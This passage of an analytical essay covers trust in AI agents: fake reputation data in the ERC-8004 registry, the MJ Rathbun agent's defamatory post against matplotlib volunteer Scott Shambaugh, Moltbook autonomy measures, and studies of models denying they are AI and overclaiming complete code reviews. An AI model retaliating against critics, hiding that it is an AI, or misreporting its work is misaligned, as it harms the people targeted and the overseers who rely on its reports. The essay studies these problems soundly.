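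In that text, an agent had to authorise a client before the client could leave feedback, and scores ran from 0 to 100. In the version people actually use, anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operators can rate it with almost any number, even if they have never hired it.

### How much of the registry is in use

*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 entries, all registered within 7.7 hours on 29 January 2026. The agents belonged to 394 wallets (the accounts that hold tokens), and the ten largest owners had 51.4% of them. Only 2,144 entries pointed to a registration file, and Liu could retrieve and read 72 of those files.

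Launch-day entries could be unrepresentative, since people often rush to claim low numbers. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May. The share with a valid file listing at least one service was 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. That is roughly 12,000 agents, though listing a service doesn't prove that it works. The validation registry was not yet running on any of the three blockchains.

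Concentrated ownership had some innocent explanations. One account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them to different addresses, so it seems to have been registering agents for other people.

The reputation data look worse. Of the roughly 155,000 feedback records Xiong and colleagues found, at least 98.7% on each blockchain contained neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. To look for Sybil attacks, they traced who first funded each reviewer's wallet and grouped reviewers with a common funder. This flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A common funder doesn't prove collusion, because a platform might fund wallets for many real customers. But reviewers in the largest groups also moved from agent to agent giving the same scores and tags, which is hard to explain as independent opinion. Without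 the flagged feedback, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no feedback.

Faking a score is also very cheap, because submitting a rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent and few ratings are needed. The registry's own summary is a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, which added up to about 155,000, so a single new rating of −155,000 would have brought the average to zero. Even if the registry capped each rating at 100, a typical agent would need only one extra perfect rating to pass an average of 90.

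Defenders of ERC-8004 can point out that its designers expected each client to choose which reviewers to count rather than rely on the plain average. But Xiong and colleagues report that the systems for rating reviewers don't exist yet. Little money is at stake so far, since the median agent on Base had received 70 cents, counting only agents whose payments they could identify.

OB-David reports a more favourable result in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, which covers Ethereum up to 9 June. Agents that were more active on the blockchain tended to have better reputations after adjustment. That could mean clients return to good agents, or that the busiest operators also arrange the most reviews.

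### Replacing Pip one part at a time

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should go beyond a name or wallet address and link the operator, the contact point, the model or software version, control of the wallet, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. But each of these can change while the agent keeps its name.

Suppose Pip has an entry in ERC-8004 as well as Ana's credential, and the following changes happen over one winter.

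| The change | Checks that still pass | Checks that fail | What Pip's old record is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana switches Pip to a cheaper model | Pip's signature, Ana's credential and the registry number | None, unless the credential names the model | It is a weaker guide to the quality of the translations |
| She rewrites its instructions to favour speed | All of them | None | Very little, if Pip used to check its work and now doesn't |
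| She deletes its memory files | All of them | None | It still indicates general skill, but Pip has lost each project's preferred terms and any promises it made |
| She sells Pip to Ben, with its key | Pip's signature and the registry number | Ana's credential, once she revokes it | It depends on what Ben intends |
| Ben replaces the key | The registry number, and new signatures once Pip's document lists the new key | Signatures made with the old key | This change alone makes no difference |

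By spring, Pip has the same name and registry number but a different model, instructions, memory, owner and key. The checks were a poor guide to which changes mattered. Rewriting the instructions may have affected Pip's work more than any other change, but Pip still passed every check. Replacing the key had no effect on the work, but a project that had saved the old key would have rejected Pip.

Engineers have worked hard to let agents keep their identities when their keys change. Ethereum's ERC-8107 relies on readable names that stay the same when the key behind them changes. ERC-8004 separates the owner's address from the wallet the agent signs with. According to Quicknode (2026), the owner can authorise a new signing wallet if that wallet also signs to confirm the change.

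A change of model is harder to detect. A developer on Ethereum's discussion forum pointed out that under *ERC-8004* the language model isn't part of the agent's signature, even though agents can behave very differently with different models. Ramil and colleagues describe how someone could exploit this by building a good reputation with one model and then secretly substituting a malicious one. They propose adding a digest of the declared model to the agent's identity and continually comparing the agent's behaviour with what that model should produce. This might expose a crude substitution, but a model that translated well for months and then slipped a harmful link into one document would be much harder to catch, because nearly all its behaviour would look right.

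Selling an agent can transfer its reputation to someone who did nothing to earn it. Another developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion objected that an agent's ratings don't guarantee the same results after someone buys it. Liu recorded 1,961 transfers in roughly the first two weeks, involving 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents, though some were probably platforms handing agents to their users.

A client can at least see an ordinary transfer in the registry, and the transfer also clears the agent's payment wallet. Ethereum's *ERC-8217* would make sales less visible by letting an owner bind an agent's registration to another token, such as one for a cartoon character. Whoever buys that token then controls the agent, but the ownership record in ERC-8004 doesn't change, so a client who looked only there would miss the sale.

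The old record may still be useful after a sale. People trust a restaurant whose cooks have all left, partly because the owner would lose money if the food got worse. If Ben paid $500 for Pip because of its good reputation, he has a reason to protect it. But he could also have bought Pip planning to collect $2,000 in advance payments and disappear.

Registries could help by dating every change and attaching each rating to the version of the agent that earned it. A project could then see that Pip's 200 good reviews came before the new model and the sale. But if every small change started a new record, no agent would build up a substantial one. OpenClaw agents revise their own memory files all the time, so it makes more sense to discount old ratings after a large change than to discard them after each edit.

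Copying causes a different problem, because Ana could sell Pip to Ben and keep a copy of the folder and the key. Two agents with the same name would then pass the same signature check. Otsuka and colleagues note that nobody can prevent a second copy of an agent from running unless the agent is tied to particular hardware. Ben should therefore replace the key as soon as he takes over.

### Why cheap new names weaken reputation

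Pip's owner can also abandon a bad record by giving the same agent a new identifier. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, strangers repeatedly meet in pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see how a player has behaved under their current name, but anyone can return under a new name for free.

A known cheat can always return under a new name, so the threat of a bad reputation only works if a community treats all newcomers, including honest ones, worse than established members. In "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms," Friedman and Resnick showed that this treatment can sustain a good deal of cooperation, and that no other arrangement does much better while names stay free. The social cost in the title is the distrust that honest newcomers face.

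Suppose a translation agent earns $2 on an ordinary job, but can cheat by taking $50 in advance and delivering nothing. If clients trust newcomers fully, its owner can collect the $50, change the agent's name and do it again. If clients instead start every newcomer on 40 small jobs that pay 50 cents each, starting again costs the owner $1.50 per job, or $60 in total, which is more than the $50 gained by cheating. But 1,000 honest agents that join would also lose $60 each, or $60,000 in total.

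Other remedies try to discourage cheats at a lower cost to everyone else.

| Remedy | Why a cheat would hesitate | What it costs an honest newcomer | How a cheat might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of newcomers | Each new name has to earn trust again | $60 in lost earnings | Prepare several names in advance |
| Entry fee | Each new name costs more than the $50 gain | A little over $50, once | Cheat for larger sums |
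| Deposit | The agent's owner loses it if a client proves a complaint | The use of the money until the owner gets it back | Make the complaint hard to prove |
| Owner-backed credential | The owner's later agents inherit the bad record | Some privacy | Pay someone else to act as the owner |

An entry fee of just over $50 costs an honest agent nearly as much as the 40 small jobs. But whoever collects the fee could spend it on running the registry, whereas the work clients withheld is lost. Friedman and Resnick also considered entry fees, but a fee that deters a rich cheat may keep out poor newcomers. That would be a drawback for someone like Ana, who lets Pip work unpaid for volunteer projects.

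A deposit is cheaper for honest agents because they get it back. It has to be larger than the gain from cheating, though, since some complaints will fail. If clients can prove half the cases of cheating, the deposit must exceed $100 to outweigh a $50 gain. At 4% interest, tying up $100 for a year costs an honest owner $4. But someone has to judge whether a translation was bad enough to forfeit the money, and a dishonest client could complain about good work to get a refund.

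With an owner-backed credential, Ana can create as many agents as she likes, but clients can see that they are all hers. If Pip cheats and she replaces it with Pop, Pop starts with Pip's bad record. This works only if Ana can't easily become a new owner, so someone has to check that each owner is a distinct person. Friedman and Resnick proposed a similar scheme for people, in which a trusted intermediary would give each person one permanent pseudonym for a given community. Cryptography would keep the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belonged to whom.

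The same remedies apply to people who create a thousand names to review their own agent. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting influence per person or funding source rather than per wallet, because anyone can open another wallet. They also suggest requiring reviewers to put up a stake, which they lose if someone successfully disputes their review, and linking feedback to a real payment or task.

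A deposit seems enough for small jobs, because the client mainly needs compensation if the work goes wrong. When an agent could cause losses far larger than any deposit its owner would post, the client has more reason to ask who the owner is.

### What an identifier doesn't make the agent

Designers often call these systems "self-sovereign identity", a phrase first used for people who want control over their own digital credentials. For Pip, the phrase means only that no central registrar issued the name, though it can sound as if the agent has some kind of independence or rights.

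An identifier doesn't give Pip legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The law grants this to companies but not to agents, so if a client claimed to have "a contract with Pip", a court would have to look for the person or company on the other side. A wallet in Pip's name doesn't make Pip the owner of the money in it either.

Moral standing is separate from both legal personhood and having a cryptographic key. A being has moral standing if its interests count for their own sake, so that someone can wrong it. Philosophers disagree about what this requires, and many look to the capacity to suffer. A newborn baby has moral standing but can't sign anything, and a company can own a building but can't feel anything. An ordinary web server has a cryptographic key but neither legal personhood nor moral standing. Whether any AI system has interests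 that matter is a serious question, but a registry number isn't evidence either way. When Ana revokes Pip's credential, she is withdrawing her own backing, not punishing Pip.

### Could the owner hide behind the agent?

Critics worry that people will use an agent's separate identity to avoid blame. Suppose Pip takes $2,000 in advance from ten clients and delivers nothing. The clients dealt with Pip, paid Pip's wallet and rated Pip's work. By the time they complain, Ana has emptied the wallet and says Pip acted on its own. Ramil and colleagues' list of threats includes an owner who denies responsibility for what an autonomous agent did.

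Someone who sets up a company can often limit their losses to what they put into it, because the law treats the company as a separate person. Pip isn't a legal person, so giving it a name and a key doesn't limit Ana's losses. It may make her hard to identify, though, because ERC-8004 registers the owner as a wallet address, which ten disappointed clients can't sue.

The main reply is that the credential can name the owner. Ramil and colleagues would use a time-limited authorisation to bind each agent's actions to a responsible person. Ana's credential for Pip already contains the signed statement "Ana owns this agent and answers for its work". If a client keeps a copy, she can hardly deny her connection to Pip later. Clients could refuse to pay in advance unless an agent had such a credential, and an intermediary could keep the owner's name sealed unless there was a dispute.

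Ana might still revoke the credential on Monday, let Pip collect payments on Tuesday, and then argue that she had withdrawn her backing. A careful client would check the credential's status just before paying and save the dated result. If Ana sells Pip to Ben, he should have to issue his own credential before Pip takes more work, because otherwise neither of them has accepted responsibility for that work.

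The named owner may also be a company with no assets, or a student who lent his name for $50. The credential proves who signed it, but not that this person controls the agent or can pay. Whoever checks the owner's identity could ask for evidence of control, and a client could also require a deposit for expensive work.

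## Can outsiders tell whether an agent acts on its own?

If Pip cheats its clients and Ana says it acted on its own, the clients can't easily check, because they saw Pip's messages but not what Ana told it or when. "On its own" can also mean several things. Suppose Pip publishes a blog post attacking a maintainer who rejected its translation. Ana's part could have been any of the following.

| What Ana did | What the model did |
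|---|---|
| Wrote the post and published it through Pip's account | Nothing |
| Told Pip to attack the maintainer | Wrote and published the post |
| Read Pip's draft and let it go out | Chose to attack, and wrote the post |
| Wrote "don't let anyone push you around" in Pip's instructions months earlier | Chose the target, wrote the post and published it |
| Let Pip rewrite its own instructions and never read them | Wrote the combative instructions as well as the post |

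Readers of the blog might see the same post in all five cases. Most people would say Pip acted on its own in the last two, although in the fourth, Ana wrote the sentence that made an attack more likely.

### The attack on a matplotlib volunteer

In February 2026 the account crabby-rathbun, which presented itself as an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, proposed a change to matplotlib's code. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes the change as a minor speed improvement for a task the project had labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, a project volunteer, closed the proposal under matplotlib's rule that a human must understand each change.

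Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the account responded by publishing an attack of about 1,100 words on its own website. In the post, the account used his past contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy, and claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". It also used personal information from elsewhere on the web and presented invented details as fact. The account then linked to the post in the matplotlib discussion. In a second post, it listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable". The account later apologised in the discussion and in another post, and kept proposing changes to other projects.

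Shambaugh wrote at the time that "more than likely" no human had told the AI to do this. He didn't yet know who ran the agent, which model it used or what its instructions said, so he relied mostly on how people usually run OpenClaw agents, which is to start them and check on them occasionally.

### What the public record showed

GitHub, the code-hosting site where this took place, shows when an account acts. With a reader's help, Shambaugh charted MJ Rathbun's activity and found that the account had acted at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into this period. Shambaugh considered the pattern good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

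The account's 59-hour stretch of activity is good evidence that software was running it, since few people could keep that up. But it doesn't show whether an operator told the agent to attack someone, because giving that order takes a minute and the agent would work through the night either way. Shambaugh also sorted the activity by time of day to learn more about the account. This didn't help, because the agent was often replying to other people and its busy hours mostly matched those of American users.

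His other inferences have the same weakness. Each relies on traces that outsiders could see, but an operator who ordered the attack could have left similar ones.

| What outsiders could see | What Shambaugh inferred | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Long posts in quick succession, with research and factual errors | A language model wrote them | The operator could have asked the model for them |
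| An apology and no further attacks | The motive wasn't trolling | An operator alarmed by the reaction could have ordered the apology |
| The attack still online after the apology | Nobody was supervising the agent | An operator who enjoyed the attention had a reason to leave it up |
| A later statement by the operator, in a different style from the agent's posts | A person wrote the statement and a model wrote the posts | This doesn't show who decided on the attack |

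Sources disagree even about some of the visible facts. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* says the agent deleted its attack after the backlash, whereas Shambaugh cites the fact that the post stayed online as evidence. Pixel Envy also called it irresponsible to take an extraordinary story at face value, and thought a mix of generated text and human intervention was likely. Gizmodo's *It’s Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* found some of the coverage too credulous.

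A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) pointed out that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing its prompt. The prompt alone wouldn't be enough either, because an operator can send further messages at any time.

### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, in a statement on MJ Rathbun's blog, so whoever wrote it could publish there. Shambaugh had earlier asked anyone claiming to be the operator to prove it by sending him a unique key and posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A check like that can link a person to an agent without showing that the person's story is true.

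According to the statement, which Shambaugh quotes at length, the agent was a kind of social experiment to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw in a virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had it schedule its own reminders to check for mentions, look for projects and propose changes. The operator also told it to blog often, so they could follow its work without receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

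The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claimed to have said only "you should act more professional" when the agent reported the negative reaction. The operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but seems to have left out a "not". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that the operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

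The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, "Don't stand down", "Champion Free Speech" and "Don't be an asshole". The file doesn't mention Shambaugh or contain instructions to attack critics. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it looked, with none of the tricks people use to get a model past its safety training.

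It is unclear who wrote the combative lines. Some contain spelling mistakes that suggest a person, while others read like a model's prose. The operator said they didn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the file. OpenClaw's default instructions invite an agent to revise this file, and MJ Rathbun spent time early on at Moltbook, where it could have picked up ideas from other agents' posts. But the file also required the agent to tell its user about any change, so if the agent added the lines, either it failed to report them or the operator missed or forgot the message.

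The agent's own statements don't help much. In one comment, it said that guidance to stop arguing with maintainers came only after the matplotlib incident, which fits the operator's story. But in the same comment, it said it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance, and Shambaugh advised against relying heavily on the comment.

### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator ordering, reviewing or approving it. He gives a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no persistent agent and a person wrote it by hand or prompted it in an ordinary chat session. These figures are personal judgments rather than calculations.

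The 75% covers two versions of events. Either the operator wrote the combative instructions, or the agent developed them through its own edits. Shambaugh thinks the most likely version is in between, with the operator writing several lines, the agent changing and adding others, and the operator supervising it only loosely.

Shambaugh considers it nearly four times as likely that the agent attacked unprompted as that its operator ordered the attack. The 59 hours of activity don't justify that preference, because the agent would have been running in both cases. The operator's denial is also weak evidence, since someone who had ordered the attack would probably deny it too. Shambaugh's better argument is that the operator had no obvious motive, because there was little reason beforehand to expect the post to attract much attention. Somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of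 the story spreading, but Shambaugh thinks it was probably the work of opportunists unconnected to the agent.

However, the operator could send messages throughout the 59 hours, stayed anonymous, and offered what Shambaugh calls a half-hearted apology. One of his readers suggested that the operator was role-playing through the agent and took the rejection personally. Someone who distrusts anonymous statements could reasonably put the chance that the operator ordered the attack well above 20%.

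Shambaugh says it matters little to people in his position whether an operator ordered the attack or the agent acted on its own, because personalised harassment is now easy to produce either way. The difference does affect how to prevent another attack. The threat of punishment might deter an operator who would order one, but an operator who never reads the agent's posts has to start reading them or require approval before the agent publishes.

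### Measuring the gaps between posts

The MJ Rathbun case involves one agent, but Li tried to tell whether agents were acting on their own across a whole social network, Moltbook, using 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents. Moltbook instructed agents to check the site at intervals of at least four hours, so Li expected agents left alone to post at fairly even intervals and human prompting to disrupt that pattern.

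Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically lie from the mean. Dividing by the mean allows an account that posts hourly to be compared with one that posts daily.

Suppose one account leaves gaps of 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8 hours. The mean is 4.0 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.04. Another account leaves gaps of 0.2, 9, 0.5, 14 and 1.3 hours. Its mean is 5.0 hours and its standard deviation is about 5.5, so its coefficient is about 1.1. Li would count the first account as autonomous and the second as human-influenced.

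Li classified only accounts with at least five posts, which left 9,838.

| Coefficient | Li's reading | Accounts | Share of the 9,838 | Share of all 55,932 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Fewer than five posts | Not classified | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

The 54.8% is a share of accounts, not of activity, and it leaves out more than four-fifths of accounts. "Human-influenced" may mean only that someone asked a real agent for a post. People have misread the figure, including Shambaugh, who cites it as an estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity and uses it to support his 5% explanation.

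Li also looked for the first accounts to post about six topics that had made Moltbook famous, such as agents' consciousness and a mock religion called Crustafarianism. None of the six started with an account that Li counted as clearly autonomous, and three started with irregular accounts. Li concluded that the episodes behind the headlines were overwhelmingly human-driven.

### Why timing is a weak guide

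Regular gaps between posts show that the account uses a scheduler, but they don't show who chose the words. Someone could write 40 posts on a Sunday afternoon and have a simple script publish one every four hours. The account would score almost zero, and Li would count it as autonomous even though a person wrote every post. More commonly, the scheduler would start a real agent with standing instructions to promote its owner's cryptocurrency.

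Gaps between posts can also be uneven without a person's involvement, because an OpenClaw agent may decide at a wake-up that it has nothing to say. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, independently of its other wake-ups. The coefficient of variation of the gaps is then √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half its wake-ups scores about 0.71, which Li would call unclear. To score below 0.5, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups.

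The coin-toss agent never scores above 1, so a higher score needs another explanation. The cause could be a person, but it could also be a computer that someone switches off for the weekend, or a budget for model calls that has run out.

Li checked the timing measure against two others. One searched the posts for signs such as promotional language and phrases reporting a finished task. The other used the X accounts behind the agents, for example whether they had any followers. Neither was related to timing. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 in both comparisons. Li takes this to mean that timing, content and ownership capture different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, but we would also expect this result if the timing measure didn't detect human involvement at all.

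Li also had no accounts whose true status was known, so nobody can say how often the method is wrong. Without that error rate, the headline figure of 54.8% of accounts with irregular timing can't establish how many accounts people prompt. Suppose irregular timing shows up in 90% of the accounts that people prompt and 10% of those they leave alone. People would then be prompting about 56% of all accounts. But if irregular timing shows up in half of the accounts left alone, people would be prompting only about 12%.

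### The outage test

Li's main evidence that the method works comes from an outage. After a security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, according to Li, and reset the access tokens that let agents post. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% "overall". Li concluded that the human-influenced agents had come back first, which would mean the timing measure reflected a real difference.

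However, a person had to reconnect every agent after the reset, including those that normally ran unattended. If an agent returned quickly, its owner had noticed the outage and acted, but an owner who checks Moltbook every hour may still leave all the writing to the agent.

Li's paper also gives conflicting accounts of who returned first. In one passage, Li writes that agents on a schedule needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed posting before human operators did, and reports that 47.9% of active authors looked autonomous between 3 and 6 February. The 36.9% figure is hard to reconcile with the 54.8% that Li classifies as irregular elsewhere. The dates are inconsistent too. The stated start and end of the outage, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are 68 hours apart. A start on 1 February, a date Li also gives, would fit a 44-hour outage, but Li counts 101 comments from four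 accounts on 2 February, when the site was supposedly down.

The outage may also have distorted the scores. If an agent posted exactly every four hours for the whole fortnight, except for the 44 hours when the site was offline, that one gap would raise its coefficient from 0 to about 1.02, and Li would count the agent as human-influenced. Li describes leaving out gaps of less than a second, but doesn't mention leaving out the outage. If the outage was included, accounts that posted before the breach and came back afterwards would tend to look irregular however they worked, while accounts that joined later wouldn't be affected. That could explain part of the difference between the early returners and everyone else.

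The decline of some topics after the restart is also ambiguous. Posts with anti-human content fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of the total, which Li reads as a sign that people had been promoting them. But posts using the phrase "my human" also fell sharply, from 17.2% to 4.4%, which Li attributes to a disruption to the site's suggested topics. Jokes and fashions can also fade within a week on their own.

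Li wrote the paper in under three weeks, using AI tools for much of the data work, and warns that errors may remain. Timing still seems useful for detecting coordination. Four accounts produced 32.4% of the comments in Li's initial period, and when two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. *When Agents Talk* describes spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in a minute. Patterns like these are strong evidence of automation, but a simple script could produce them without any AI agent.

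### People behind the accounts

Willison recorded that Moltbook's homepage described the site as a network for AI agents, with humans "welcome to observe". But people could get past its CAPTCHA for agents, and the security breach made it even easier to post as an agent. According to Li, the company Wiz found access keys for about 1.5 million agents in a database that anyone could read. The database linked those agents to roughly 17,000 human accounts. Journalists at 404 Media found that outsiders could post as any agent on the site. A post from that period may therefore have come from someone other than the named agent or its owner.

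People could also tell a real agent what to write about. Hotel Existence's *openclaw adventures*, a personal blog, describes an ordinary case. The blogger connected an agent to Moltbook, let it make a first post, and then asked it to write one about replicants and social networks. Readers on Moltbook had no way to tell which of the two posts the blogger had requested.

Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about owners in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*. They studied 30,076 Moltbook agents that ran on a regular schedule, interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. Fifty of the 53 had changed their agent's setup during the period the survey asked about, and about two-thirds made changes at least once a week. So an agent can run on a regular schedule even though its owner often steers it.

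The owners interviewed varied widely in how much they steered their agents. One avoided giving his agent a task, talked with it at length about books and culture, and waited for it to say something original. Another noticed that his agent kept responding to the same things, so he widened its subject from food affordability to finance. A third cared little what his agent said as long as it earned karma (the site's points) and nobody flagged it as spam. All three left at least some of the writing to their agents, but the second influenced what his agent wrote about much more directly.

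The survey probably overstates how involved the typical owner is. It covered only agents with unusually distinctive output whose owners the researchers could find, and 18.6% of the owners they contacted gave usable answers. An owner who set up an agent in January and forgot about it was unlikely to reply. Changing an agent's model or sources also gives an owner much less control than dictating its posts.

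### Who writes about "we agents"

When agents post on behalf of agents as a group, for instance about their rights or the threats they face, they can seem to have reached a shared view. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) counted the Moltbook accounts that wrote this way between 19 April and 3 May. They classed a post as a strong identity claim if the account spoke for AI agents as a group and also did at least two of three things: described a shared situation, set agents apart from others such as humans or AI companies, or said what agents were owed or what threatened them.

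Only 26 of the 227 accounts in the analysis made any strong claim, and two of them made 44% of the claims. In posts about law and regulation, a single account made 46% of the strong claims. The apparently widespread reaction to the news came largely from a few busy accounts. Cha and Kim point out that these accounts' prompts or training may have inclined them towards such language. The researchers couldn't confirm that every account belonged to an AI, and the text alone doesn't show whether an owner had asked for the claims.

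The counts are also uncertain. A language model, Qwen, classified the posts, and a second one, Claude Sonnet, rechecked 100 of them. Their agreement on strong claims had a kappa of 0.37, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude confirmed only 19 of the 50 strong claims that Qwen had found in this sample. At that rate, only about 30 of the study's 78 strong claims would remain. Strong claims were rare by either count, but each author's exact share depends on which model classified the posts.

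### Records that would settle it

The public records of the MJ Rathbun case cover only what the agent did on GitHub and its blog. To find out who decided on the attack, outsiders would most need the following.

| Record | What it would help show | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| The full text the model received before it wrote the attack | Whether anyone had asked for an attack | The operator and the company that hosted the model |
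| The operator's messages to the agent, with times | Whether the operator ordered or approved the post | The operator and any messaging service they used |
| Dated versions of SOUL.md and the memory files | When "Don't stand down" appeared, and whether the agent added it | The operator |
| The agent program's log of runs | Whether a scheduled wake-up or a message started the run | The operator |
| GitHub's access records | Whether the post came from the agent's machine or another one | GitHub |

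The most important evidence is the text the model received. If it contained only the standing instructions, the agent's notes and Shambaugh's reply, nobody ordered the attack during that run. But the notes could still contain an earlier order, for example if the operator had told the agent a week before to retaliate against anyone who rejected its code. An investigator would therefore also need the earlier messages and file versions.

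The records would also have to be complete. One message asking for the attack would prove that the operator ordered it, but a log without such a message proves little if the operator could have deleted one. Copies held by a model company or a messaging service are more convincing because the operator can't easily alter them. An operator who wanted to be believed could also have each entry in the agent's log sent to an outside service as soon as it was written.

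With the full text of the instructions, researchers could also run the same model on them 100 times. If 60 of the runs produced a personal attack, the instructions had made one likely, and the operator should have expected it. If only one did, chance played a much larger part. The operator would be responsible for leaving the agent unsupervised in both cases, but the first result would suggest a reckless setup and the second a risk that even a careful operator might have missed.

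A similar approach would improve the Moltbook research. Li suggests controlled experiments in which researchers know which agents people are prompting. They could, for instance, run 200 agents, prompt half of them at irregular times, and see how often the timing method sorts them correctly.

None of this helps much with MJ Rathbun unless the operator releases the logs. The model companies could supply only part of what is missing, because the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company would see everything the agent was doing.

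## Can an agent's word about its authority and conduct be trusted?

Without an agent's logs, as in the MJ Rathbun case, outsiders have little evidence beyond what the agent and its operator say. Sites are usually in the same position. When Ana's agent reaches a checkout, it may write "I am authorized to buy these shoes", but a thief's agent can write the same sentence.

### What a bare statement is worth

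A statement is useful evidence only if honest agents are more likely to make it than dishonest ones. Suppose 900 honest agents and 100 dishonest ones visit a shop, and all of them say they are authorized. The chance that a given agent is honest was 90% before the shop read its statement and is still 90% afterwards, so the shop has learned nothing.

Now suppose 80% of the honest agents and 4% of the dishonest ones hold a credential that the shop can verify.

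| What the shop sees | Honest agents | Dishonest agents | Chance that the agent is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement alone | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| The statement and a credential | 720 | 4 | 99.4% |
| The statement and no credential | 180 | 96 | 65.2% |

The credential is informative because an honest agent is 20 times as likely as a dishonest one to hold it. If fraudsters got better at obtaining credentials and 40% of them held one, the share of credential holders that are honest would fall from 99.4% to 94.7%. A shop might hesitate to refuse all agents without a credential, because it would turn away 180 honest agents to stop 96 dishonest ones (last row).

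Some statements are more believable than "I am authorized". If an agent gives the number of an earlier order, the shop can look it up. An agent that admits to being an AI on a site that blocks AIs is also fairly believable, because the admission can get it blocked.

### Whether models admit to being AI

A moderator or bank clerk who suspects that a correspondent is an AI can ask, but the answer depends heavily on what the operator has told the model to be.

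*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of AI in romance scams, tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 would admit to being AI when instructed to keep up a human persona. The researchers gave each model five challenges, such as "Are you an AI?", 20 times each. No model admitted it in any of the 300 answers. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the test used a single set of instructions, so current models may do better. But the result shows that three leading developers had not trained their models to put honesty about being an AI above an operator's instructions.

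In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 models that anyone can download four questions about their expertise, such as how they had acquired their knowledge. When the models were given no profession, or were told they were AI assistants, they acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of answers. When they were given a human profession, they did so in 36.2%. The rate was 60.1% for a financial adviser and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon, and some models given the neurosurgeon role described going to medical school and doing a surgical residency.

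Diep never asked the models directly whether they were AI, so many of the other answers neither disclosed nor denied it. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the 16 models tested, classified the answers. Its labels matched Diep's on 168 of 177 answers, which gives confidence in the large gap between conditions but less in small differences.

In a second experiment, Diep kept the neurosurgeon role but added a line telling the model to be honest if anyone asked what it really was. The disclosure rate rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. The effect of the specific line ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points in one model to a rise of 89.5 in another, and larger models didn't reliably disclose more often than small ones.

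An account's claim to be an AI is better evidence than a claim to be a person, because few people have a reason to pose as software, though some did on Moltbook. An agent may claim to be human simply because its operator wrote a human biography into a file such as SOUL.md.

### Whether agents report their work truthfully

In the running example, the agent might also tell the shop that it has deleted Ana's card number, or that it checked the returns policy before ordering. Most research on such reports concerns coding agents, because the programs that run them record everything they open and change.

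In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 current models to review sets of files, for instance to check a billing service for security problems. Each set was small enough for the model to take in at once. The researchers did not break the tools or press the agent to lie, and the prompt asked it to report how it had scoped its review. They then compared the report with the record of what the agent had opened, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

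In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent had not covered every file. There were 774 such runs, and they divided as follows:

- In 409, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review.
- In 213, it didn't mention the gap.
- In 152, it disclosed that the review was incomplete.

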